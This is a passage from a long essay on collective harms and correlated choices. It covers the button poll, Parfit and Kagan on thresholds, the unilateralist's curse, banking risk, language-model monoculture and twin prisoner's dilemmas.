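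In the button poll, suppose a voter's curve has a single peak and it is above 50%, so the most likely result is a blue win. The curve then rises towards the middle on the losing side, and the expected number of lives saved by pressing blue is at least *F*(1/2), the voter's own risk of dying. On average, then, pressing blue never loses more lives than it saves. If the peak is below 50%, Ord's proof guarantees only that the expected number of lives saved is at least blue's chance of winning. When that chance is 30%, the guarantee is 0.3 lives saved against a 0.7 risk of dying.

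Barnett gets a higher minimum for the chance of a decisive vote by assuming that, if the favourite fails to get a majority, there is at least an even chance that they lose by less than ten percentage points. In American Senate races from 2010 to 2018, the polling favourite lost 12 times, and 11 of those losses were that narrow. The chance of a decisive vote is then at least 10*p*/*n*, where *p* is the underdog's chance of winning and *n* is the number of voters. In a button poll where red is the favourite, pressing blue therefore saves at least 5*p* lives on average and carries a 1 − *p* chance of dying, so it saves more lives than it loses on average whenever blue has more than a one-in-six chance of winning.

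That result deserves some suspicion. Senate pollsters ask people about a choice they will actually make, and have had decades to learn from their errors. Nobody has held the button poll with lives at stake, so we don't know whether a forecast of it would be off by three points or thirty.

### What the disagreement turns on

Many defenders of red accept that the result is uncertain but still think the calculation favors red. A voter might think every blue share from 25% to 75% is equally likely. Blue then loses half the time, and when it does, 3 billion others die on average. Red looks like the only sane choice if pressing blue is described as lowering the expected number of other deaths from 1,500,000,000 to 1,499,999,999 in exchange for a 50% chance of dying.

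But those figures favour blue if all lives count equally, because the voter gives up half a life in expectation and saves a whole one. Saving that life matters even beside 1.5 billion others, just as it matters that a doctor saves one patient in an epidemic, however many others die. The case for red therefore needs a reason other than the expected number of lives saved.

Perhaps people are entitled to give their own lives extra weight. For this voter, a weight above 2 is enough to justify pressing red, which is modest. Few people would accept a 50% chance of dying to save one stranger, and few would blame someone who refused. Parents also owe more to their own children than to other people's, and would leave them behind if they died. I suspect many parents who feel drawn to blue would want their ten-year-old to press red.

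One could also deny that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth as much as a sure benefit of the same average size. Pressing blue has a 1-in-4-billion chance of saving 4 billion people. That averages to one life saved, but a voter can be all but certain that it will save nobody. Barnett finds this view tempting in ordinary elections, but answers it with an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose that nuclear engineers ignored every risk of one in a million or less. A reactor has many components, each of which might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With enough reactors, a catastrophe would soon follow.

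The example of the engineers supports pressing blue less than it seems to. The engineers' risks add up because each component carries a separate risk every day, whereas the chances in the button poll all depend on the same event. Either the vote lands exactly on the threshold and about 4 billion people are all decisive, or nobody is. Even after 8 billion people have pressed, it is still nearly certain that no single press mattered. Parfit also holds that no chance is too small to count when the stakes are very high, and the case for blue depends on that claim. The claim is plausible even without the example, because someone who ignored all chances of 1 in 4 billion could run an experiment with that chance of killing half of humanity, just out of curiosity.

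The remaining possibility is that blue will lose. Clicking on a poll carries no risk, so a defender of red can argue that far more people would press red if they believed the buttons were real. If blue can't get above 40%, red is right even for a voter who counts all lives equally. A participant in *To blue or not to blue?* suggests that if the blue pressers are already doomed, there may even be a duty to press red, because the voter's own life has value too and pressing blue would waste it.

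The case for blue is strongest for a voter who expects blue to win but isn't sure. Suppose the voter's belief is a bell curve centred on 58%, with about a two-in-three chance that the true share is within five points of that. Pressing blue then saves 1.1 lives on average, at a 5% risk of death. To prefer red, the voter would have to value their own life at about 20 times a stranger's. This risk is much smaller than the coin toss that made red look so reasonable, and people do run risks of this size to rescue others. If the same bell curve is centred on 42%, pressing blue still saves 1.1 lives on average, but the voter's risk of death rises to 95%. That is still a small net gain in expected lives, though only an extremely selfless person would accept those odds.

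Counting lives also leaves out the harm to survivors that a decisive press would prevent. The sudden death of nearly half of humanity would ruin the lives of a great many survivors, including people who pressed red to be safe. This strengthens the case for blue, but only if blue has a real chance of winning.

### Harms with no visible threshold

Everyone in the button poll knows where the threshold is, but most shared harms have no known threshold. A single car journey may do harm even though nobody can point to the one that makes a city's air unhealthy.

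In an imaginary case that Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and thinks they act just as wrongly as they used to.

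He offers two explanations. The simpler one is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. On this view, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, and the total is as large as when he tortured one person severely. The other is that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, whatever his own act adds.

Parfit asks whether a Harmless Torturer acts wrongly because of the extra pain he himself causes or because of the harm the torturers cause together. He imagines a day when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once, and nobody notices any difference. If the extra pain is what makes a Harmless Torturer's act wrong, this man acts wrongly too. Parfit is inclined to think so, but he knows many people who disagree.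 He therefore prefers to appeal to what groups do together, which both sides can accept.

For consequentialists, this is an awkward place to end up. They would like to condemn each torturer for what he himself does. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that they can. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. If many people acting in some way makes things worse, then at some point one more person acting that way makes things worse.
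2. Someone who doesn't know where those points are has a small chance of causing a large harm. On average, this comes to about their share of the total harm.
3. In the cases that trouble consequentialists, that share outweighs whatever good the act does.
4. So each person ought not to act that way.

Kagan calls an act that makes things worse in this way a trigger. The first claim holds for the button poll because the question states the threshold. It is harder to show that the claim holds for torture and pollution.

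### Does every such harm have a trigger?

Kagan imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels nothing with no switches on and is in agony with all of them on. At least one switch must change how he feels. If turning on each extra switch felt no different to him, he would have to give the same answer every time he was asked whether he was in pain. He would say no with no switches on, so he would still have to say no with all thousand on, when he would obviously say yes.

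The change can be smaller than a jump from no pain to pain. The victim might hesitate slightly more, or report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. He might also miss the change when comparing two neighbouring settings directly, and detect it only by comparing each with the machine turned off.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky disputed this step in a 2011 reply to Kagan. The victim's answer has to change somewhere, but it can change without any change in how much pain he is in. People can give different answers about the same borderline case on different occasions. If "in pain" has no sharp boundary, there may be no particular switch that moves the victim from not being in pain to being in pain.

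A consequentialist reply, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), argues that supposed cases in which people together cause harm but no single contribution makes a difference are always misdescribed. Either many of the contributions each do a very small amount of harm, or a few of them trigger a large amount, and the expected harm of one contribution is much the same either way. This is convincing for harms that come in degrees. It doesn't matter which switch makes it correct to call the victim's state "pain" if each switch, or some of them, makes him feel a little worse. But the reply gives up Kagan's attempt to do without unnoticeable harms and returns to Parfit's simpler explanation, so it won't convince people who think pain can't get worse without being noticed.

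Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, concedes that earlier arguments for universal triggers were flawed and offers a different one. If each outcome in a series is exactly as good as the one before it, then the last is exactly as good as the first. So if the last is worse than the first, at least one outcome is not exactly as good as the one before it. Unlike Kagan's argument, this one doesn't depend on what a victim would say, so it is harder to resist.

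A series of steps could turn a good outcome into a bad one without any single step making things worse, because each outcome could be on a par with the one before. Philosophers say two outcomes are on a par when neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A career in music and a career in law might be on a par, in which case a small pay rise in one wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if they were exactly equal. Hedden accepts that no single contribution makes the outcome worse in such cases, but argues that consequentialists can still condemn the contributions on one attractive theory of how to choose between options on a par.

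### Chickens, T-shirts and buffers

When harm occurs only at a threshold, the size of that harm can make up for one person's small chance of triggering it. Kagan gives the example of a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. A shopper who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one extra bird. The size of the crate makes no difference, because a larger crate lowers the chance and raises the harm in proportion.

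Whether one shopper's purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of sales, not on the shopper's place in the queue. If 75 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the third order by not buying. If 67 do, none of them could have changed the number of orders, including whoever bought the fiftieth chicken. Likewise, each blue presser in the button poll is decisive if blue gets a bare majority, but not if it gets a larger one.

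The shopper's calculation is nevertheless much more reliable than the voter's. The butcher's thresholds come every 25 sales, so a shopper who can't predict the day's total to within a couple of dozen has about a 1-in-25 chance of triggering one. The button poll has only one threshold, and a voter who is unsure of the result by hundreds of millions of presses may still be sure the result won't be near one half.

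Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, attacks the second claim in Kagan's argument with a case that resembles the poll in this respect. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so the 18,001st sale is a trigger. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, the chance of hitting the trigger would have to be about 1 in 5,000. A customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that the chance is far lower, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

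Richard's spare shirts are a buffer: they absorb small changes in demand before those changes reach production. Budolfson thinks the meat industry is full of buffers. When prices fall, for example, ranchers may raise the same number of cattle and feed them less. Consumers who know this can't assume that their own purchase has the average effect of everyone's purchases.

Hedden answers that thresholds still exist when there is a buffer, but they are farther apart. Kagan already allowed for rare thresholds, and crossing a rarer one usually has a bigger effect. Ranchers who feed their cattle less this year may have less to invest next year, and some may leave the business. Hedden also points out that, for a consequentialist, buying a chicken can be wrong even if the expected effect is less than one whole chicken. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, an expected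 effect of one hundredth of a chicken is enough.

Budolfson and Hedden agree about the T-shirts more than they seem to. Richard's customer knows where the threshold is and roughly how many shirts other people will buy. As Hedden notes, anyone who learns that much will usually find that their own act makes no difference, but occasionally they will find that they are right at the threshold and that their act matters enormously. Before they learn this, they have to allow for both possibilities. So Budolfson is right that detailed knowledge can excuse a purchase, but Hedden is right that merely knowing that buffers exist, which is usually all shoppers know, does not.

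Hedden accepts that small chances can fail to add up, but only in infinite groups. In one example, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven forever, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One more flip can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of making a difference. He thinks consequentialists can accept this, since people have no settled intuitions about such a case.

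### Acting well alone and badly together

Kagan accepts that a shopper who knew the exact sales figures could sometimes buy a chicken without doing any harm. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends this kind of verdict, arguing that if everyone else is certain to cause a disaster, there is no point in a futile gesture, and the fault lies with the others. On its account, the verdict is troubling only when people who are all correctly following the same moral theory together cause the disaster.

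This can happen in the button poll. Suppose 30 of the 101 voters are certain to press blue and the other 71 count every life equally. If all 71 press red, the 30 die. Yet each of the 71 has done the best they could, given what everyone else did, because switching alone would have raised the number of deaths to 31. If 21 of them had switched together, nobody would have died, and each of those 21 would also have done the best they could.

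Parfit describes problems that have this structure and concludes that doing the best act given what others do isn't enough. People should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and should persuade the group to do so if they can. The 71 voters can't persuade anyone, since each is alone in a room. At best, each can estimate how many of the others will reach the same conclusion.

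## What correlation does to the risk of catastrophe

The estimates of how often one press decides the button poll left out blocs of people who vote alike. Such blocs are common because people who read the same news or learned the same rules tend to make the same choices. Choices are correlated when they agree more often than independent choices would. Correlation can make a catastrophe far more or far less likely, depending on how many people must choose wrongly to cause it.

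Suppose two pilots each misread their altitude on 1% of flights. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1 flight in 10,000. If both rely on the same faulty instrument, both can be wrong on 1 flight in 100. Statisticians measure the difference with a correlation coefficient. For two agents who each err with probability *p*, it is

(*P*(both err) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

This is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always err together.

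Neither pilot has to influence the other for this to happen. Many Houston families left ahead of Hurricane Rita because they had all seen the same forecasts and the same pictures from New Orleans. Shared rules have a similar effect, as when every bank in a country holds the kinds of asset its regulator treats as safe. So do shared tools. *A simulation of the insurance industry* examines insurers that rely on similar risk models and warns that firms with similar portfolios may make a sell-off worse. A faulty software update that reaches every machine at once is an extreme case.

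Imitation is different because one person's choice does cause another's. A depositor who sees a queue outside the bank joins it, and the queue gets longer. Imitation takes time to spread, so someone may be able to interrupt it, whereas a shared mistake can reach everyone before anybody notices.

### One error or fifty

If 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous virus, and one leak is enough to start an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic depends on how correlated the leaks are. If the leaks are independent, the chance that no laboratory leaks is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of an epidemic is about 63%. If the laboratories are so alike that either all of them leak or none do, the chance of an epidemic is 1%.

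A hypothetical country has 100 power stations, each with a 1% chance of failing, and loses power only if at least half of them fail. The chance of a blackout is less than 1 in 10^71 if the stations fail independently, but 1% if they always fail together.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. A simple way to model them is to suppose that with probability *c* all the agents copy a single draw, and that otherwise each draws independently. In this model, *c* is also the correlation coefficient between any two agents. The risk of disaster is then

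*c* × 1% + (1 − *c*) × (the risk with independent errors)

With *c* at 0.5, the risk of an epidemic is about 32% and the risk of a blackout is about 0.5%.

| Errors needed for disaster, out of 100 | Independent errors | *c* = 0.5 | All copy one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 32% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 50 | Practically 0 | 0.5% | 1% |

The average number of errors is one throughout the table. Correlation changes only how the errors cluster. If they are independent, there is usually at least one but almost never more than a few. With perfect correlation, there are no errors 99% of the time and 100 errors the other 1%.

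Correlation starts to raise the risk when five errors are needed, which is far below half. The effect depends on whether the threshold is above the number of errors that independent agents would usually make. If each power station had a 60% chance of failing, independent failures would cause a blackout 98% of the time, and perfect correlation would cut that to 60%.

The correlation coefficient isn't enough to work out the risk, either. Suppose one day in ten is a heatwave, when each power station independently has a 10% chance of failing, and no station fails on any other day. Each still fails 1% of the time, and the coefficient between any two is 0.09. Even on a hot day only about ten stations fail, so the chance of losing half the stations is less than 1 in 10^24. If the same correlation came from copying instead, the chance would be about 1 in 1,100. Two systems with the same measured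 correlation can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to collapse, and records of ordinary days may not show which is riskier.

The button poll doesn't fit either pattern, because people die only when the vote is split. With 101 independent voters who each have a 40% chance of pressing blue, about 39 people die on average. If they all copied a single draw, the vote would be unanimous and nobody would die. With *c* at 0.5, the average is about 20. But copying helps only if nearly everyone does it. If 60 voters copy each other and all press red, any of the other 41 who press blue will die.

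### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England and released them in Australia, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to do it, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of a general problem. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of whether the action would do more good than harm differ. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

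In their model, the action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error and acts if the sum is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is below *x*. An agent refrains if their error is below −*V*, so if the errors are independent, the probability that at least one agent acts is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

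Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is harmful, with a true value of −1. A single agent has a 16% chance of overestimating that value by enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. In one of the paper's imaginary cases, 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. With 20 agents, the chance is 97%.

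The group in the model is biased towards acting because one yes outweighs any number of noes, even though no individual agent is selfish or biased towards acting. If the action were good, with a value of +1, the group would miss out only if all five agents underestimated it enough to say no, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much. The highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the item most, and the overpayment gets worse as more people bid.

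The bias is reversed when any one person can block an action. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member most pessimistic about it decides whether it passes. Some vetoes protect a country's own interests, but even five members who cared only about the common good would block too many resolutions.

This depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If all five agents made the same error, adding agents would add no risk, and the chance of a harmful action would stay at 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance is about 41%.

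### Deferring to other people

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy is for the agents to share what they know and try to agree. This can fail because people still disagree after a full discussion, or because they don't know who else is considering the same action. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a discovery that could help someone make a weapon.

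An agent can also correct for the curse without coordinating with others. Their decision only makes a difference if nobody else would act, so they should ask how good the action would look if everyone else had judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate should be before they act, assuming that true values follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread as the errors. If there is only one agent, they should act whenever their estimate is positive. With two agents, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

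This correction can easily be too large, because it assumes that the other agents' errors are independent. Four scientists who all base their estimates on the same report are much closer to one scientist than to four independent ones. If each of them requires an estimate above 1, they will pass up many good actions.

The third option is to keep one's own opinion but defer in action ("comply in action, defy in thought"). People might defer to an existing law or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each might act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California settled on guidelines in February 1975.

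Even an arbitrary rule helps. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting the tallest person decide, which removes the bias because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. The table shows how likely five agents are to take a harmful action with a true value of −1 under different rules.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | 41% | 16% |
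| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

A majority vote works so well because three people have to make the same mistake instead of one. This means that thinking alike, which helps when anyone can act alone, does harm when the group votes. Giving everyone the same briefing before a vote may teach the group something, but it also removes some of the protection that voting provides.

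Voting causes few missed opportunities. With independent errors, a majority would approve a good action with a value of +1 about 97% of the time, while the tallest person would approve it 84% of the time.

One of several objections to the principle comes from *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post which argues that people mistakenly treat the curse as a problem even for groups of rational agents. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, since an agent who makes the right correction avoids the curse without talking to anyone, but they doubt that real people can calculate that correction. An agent would need to know roughly how many others are considering the action and how closely their errors are related, and Thomas Austin could hardly have known either.

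A more serious objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with somebody who ignored what everyone around them thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if they had voted, the papers would have stayed secret.

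Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to read the papers. And even if lone actors have done more good than harm, the curse could still exist. In a society that punishes dissent, too few people act on their own judgement, and the curse raises the number towards the right level.

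That last reply is sound, but it makes the principle much less useful in practice. It implies that people should defer more only where nothing else already restrains them too much, and the model doesn't show where that is. Bostrom and colleagues think modern science may be one such place, because it rewards originality and being first. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay that takes the opposite view, observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Someone who already disapproves of an action is a poor judge of whether the person proposing it has been too optimistic.

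It is also unclear who should get a vote. Limiting the vote to those able to act is simple, but it can skew the result. A country that decided years ago that cooling the planet was a bad idea probably never built the equipment, so only countries that favored cooling would vote. Billions of people affected by the result would also have no say.

Deferring therefore makes most sense when the harm would be severe and the others who could have acted made their judgements separately. If 19 countries have each studied cooling the planet and rejected it, a twentieth that favours it has good reason to think it is mistaken. That reason is much weaker if the 19 all relied on one study, because their refusals then add little evidence beyond the study itself.

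### The regulator's dilemma

A bank that spreads its money over many investments is less likely to fail. If every bank spreads its money in the same way, they all hold the same investments and fail at the same time. Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues explored this in *Individual Versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2011). According to the Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011), the dilemma is that making individual banks safer may make the whole financial system more dangerous.

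An example with two banks and two assets shows how this can happen. In any year, each asset independently has a 9% chance of losing 15% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 80%. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its investments.

A bank that puts everything into one asset fails whenever that asset loses value, which happens 10% of the time. A bank that splits its money evenly survives a 15% fall in one asset, because it loses only 7.5% overall. It fails if both assets fall, or if either loses 80%. Its chance of failing is 2.8%, and no other way of dividing the money is safer.

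| | A given bank fails | At least one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Both banks split their money evenly | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Splitting the money cuts each bank's chance of failure by more than two-thirds, but it nearly triples the chance that both fail together. A bank that cares only about its own survival will split its money whatever the other bank does, and a regulator who inspects the banks one at a time will approve.

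Whether this is a bad result depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. Suppose a single failure costs the public 1 unit and a joint failure costs *J* units. The expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01*J* when the banks hold different assets and 0.028*J* when both split their money. These are equal when *J* is 10, so the public is better off with specialized banks only if a joint failure is more than ten times as bad as a single one.

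If two banks make up a country's whole banking system, their failing together might well be worse than their failing at different times. When only one fails, the other can take on its customers and keep lending, but when both fail, no bank can. For two small banks in a large country, failing together is surely no worse.

The example also depends on the assets having both moderate and extreme losses. If a 15% fall were the worst possible, evenly split banks would fail only when both assets fell. Specialized banks would fail together in the same years, so diversifying would make each bank safer without adding to the risk of joint failure. Diversifying protects a bank against moderate losses, but it exposes every bank to a collapse in any of the assets.

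Beale and colleagues want banks to keep diversifying, but in different ways from one another, which they call "diverse diversification". With four assets like the two above, one bank could split its money between the first pair and the other bank between the second. Each would still fail 2.8% of the time, but both would fail together only 0.08% of the time. It is unusual to reduce joint failures without making either bank more likely to fail. The Gazette reports that the researchers would favour more distinctive strategies even if individual banks became somewhat more likely to fail.

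One proposal is to use capital requirements to encourage banks to invest differently from each other. These rules set how much of its owners' money a bank must have available to absorb losses. A bank whose investments added more to the risk of a general collapse would have to hold more capital, so banks would have a reason to differ without being told what to buy.

Beale also warned that more uniform regulation around the world could make the next crash much worse. *The systemic risk of international financial regulation (Part 2)*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, argues that harmonized rules encourage banks to herd and make the same mistakes. The danger is real, but it doesn't mean countries should drop common rules. The harmful rules are those that push banks towards the same investments. A rule that made every bank hold more capital would also be uniform, but it would make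 banks less likely to fail, alone or together.

Regulators have partly accepted the argument. *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* describes how financial oversight has moved from checking individual institutions towards monitoring the whole system. The older approach risked what critics call the fallacy of composition, the belief that a financial system must be stable if each institution in it is.

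### Algorithmic monoculture

Banks and insurers that use the same software may have even more in common than banks that follow the same rules. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that artificial intelligence could make markets more fragile if many traders acted on signals from the same model. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of a single crop that one disease can destroy.

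Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how similar language models' answers are and whether the models can answer differently from each other when they need to. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to answer 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, others had to give the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and the rest had to give a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told that there was a reward. The researchers calculated how often two independent answers matched.

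| Task | Two people | Two copies of the same model | Two models, averaged over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Give the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Give a different answer | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Copies matched far less often when they were trying to differ than when they had no reason to, but they started out so alike that they still matched about seven times as often as people did.

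The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually understood the problem. When they had to match, they looked for an answer that stood out. They chose the number 1 only 6% of the time when any positive number would do, but 79% of the time when they needed to match. When they had to differ, most wrote about choosing something obscure, which doesn't help much if the other copy reasons its way to the same obscure answer.

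If both players choose at random from *n* answers, their answers differ with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 99% with 100 answers. Two copies of a program that uses no randomness always give the same answer to the same question, however capable the program is. The players need randomness or some difference between them to give different answers reliably.

Both remedies partly worked. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model matched 12% of the time and pairs drawn from all the models matched 3%. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, also helped them differ but made them worse at matching.

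The averages hide large differences between models. Google's Gemma 3 27B matched its own copies 93% of the time even when it was supposed to differ, and without it the average would be about 23%. DeepSeek-R1 matched its copies only 11% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The instructions also differed slightly, because only the models with a partner were told to think thoroughly. When the request for any valid answer included that instruction too, copies matched 45% of the time, still three times the human rate.

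Shared mistakes between models are more worrying than a shared preference for blue, which is harmless. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that when language models get a question wrong, their wrong answers are highly correlated. A company that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the harm from correlation with a hiring example. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms each have room for a quarter of the applicants. Each firm uses an AI system that reads either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the systems read different documents, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same one.

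The firms lose out because they repeat each other's mistakes. When both read CVs, a good applicant with a poor CV is rejected by both, and a weak applicant with an impressive CV gets two offers. When one firm reads letters instead, the good applicant has a second chance. Each firm can then be more selective and still fill its positions. Both systems are as accurate as before, and neither firm has chosen a worse one.

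A loss of four percentage points is not a catastrophe, and a firm might gain more than that by switching to a much more accurate system that everyone else already uses. Sharing a model increases the danger when a mistake has to be widespread to do serious damage, as with the power stations. It can reduce the risk when a single error would be enough, but only if the model rarely makes that error. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that errors can "be duplicated across conversations" and give this as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement.

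Telling the models about the correlation made little difference. When Ballestero and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy, the copies matched about two percentage points more often when trying to match and two points less often when trying to differ. Yet that information is important, because a model's copy will probably choose the same answer it does.

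## Whether my choice tells me what others will choose

A voter alone in a room can't make anyone else press blue. But if many other people think the way this voter does, the voter's choice may be evidence of theirs. So in the button poll, "If I press blue, so will they" could be true as a claim about evidence, but not as a claim about cause.

One event is often evidence of another without influencing it. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985) imagines a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who are both dividing 507 by 13. If she gets 39, she can be fairly sure that he will too. If she first gets 49 and then finds her mistake, she changes her mind about what he probably wrote, but her correction has no effect on his answer.

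Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of evidence is ever a reason to act.

### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

The philosopher Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, rewrites the prisoner's dilemma with prizes instead of prison terms. Two players in separate rooms can each take $1,000 or leave it. A player who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the other player then receives $1 million. One player's winnings look like this:

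| | Other player leaves the $1,000 | Other player takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player leaves the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes the $1,000** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking the money gets a player $1,000 more whatever the other player does, so it is strictly dominant. Yet each player gets $1,000 if both take it and $1 million if both leave it. Now suppose the players are twins who make the same decision 99% of the time.

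Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the player's choice. A player who leaves the money should be 99% confident that the twin leaves it too, so leaving it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking it is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so under this theory the player should leave the money.

Under causal decision theory, the player should consider only what the choice can cause. The player can't affect the twin's decision, so the probability that the twin leaves the money, *q*, is the same either way. Leaving the money is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking it is worth $1,000 more, so the player should take it whatever *q* is.

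The players don't have to be nearly identical for the theories to disagree. If their choices match with probability *p*, then on evidential theory leaving is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and taking is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*, so leaving is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005. Lewis points out that even a fellow prisoner who isn't much like the player might meet this low standard.

Both sides agree that dominance can mislead. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* give the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she passes or fails, she has more fun if she doesn't study, so not studying seems dominant. The argument is bad because studying makes her more likely to pass. Dominance reasoning requires the columns of the payoff table to be independent of the choice, and the two theories differ over what kind of independence matters. The player's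 decision has no causal effect on the twin's, but it is evidence about what the twin will decide.

Lewis's title refers to a puzzle that Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Lewis argues that the other prisoner's decision can serve as the prediction, because the million only has to depend on something that resembles the player's decision and that the player can't affect.

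José Luis Bermúdez challenged this argument. One worry is that a player who is sure the twin will match has only two possible outcomes left, while a prisoner's dilemma has four. This worry has little force at Lewis's low standard, because a player who thinks a match is only slightly more likely than a mismatch has to take all four outcomes seriously. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) also defends Lewis.

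Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the players were, because it would leave him $1,000 richer whether or not the other player gave him the million. People who disagree often ask why, if taking the money is so rational, pairs who take it end up so much poorer than pairs who leave it. Causal theorists answer that each of the richer players could still have had another $1,000 by taking it.

That answer is harder to accept when the players are exact copies. *Can you control the past?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines two identical programs with identical inputs and no randomness. One can't take the money while the other leaves it, so $1,001,000 isn't a possible prize. The essay describes this as a strange kind of control over distant events. Leslie (1991) calls it "quasi-causing". If two halves of a universe matched exactly, throwing a stone at a bird in one half would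 guarantee that a stone flew in the other half too. Leslie accepts that this isn't true causation but thinks it is just as good for ensuring that something happens.

Near-perfect predictors may help the evidential side less than they seem to. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor could be almost always right only by simulating the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone deciding what to do can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. If they are the simulated one, choosing only the closed box causes the predictor to fill it, so a causal theorist can take just that box too. In Lewis's game, though, leaving the money only causes the other player to get rich, so a causal theorist who cares only about their own prize still takes the money.

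### Superrationality

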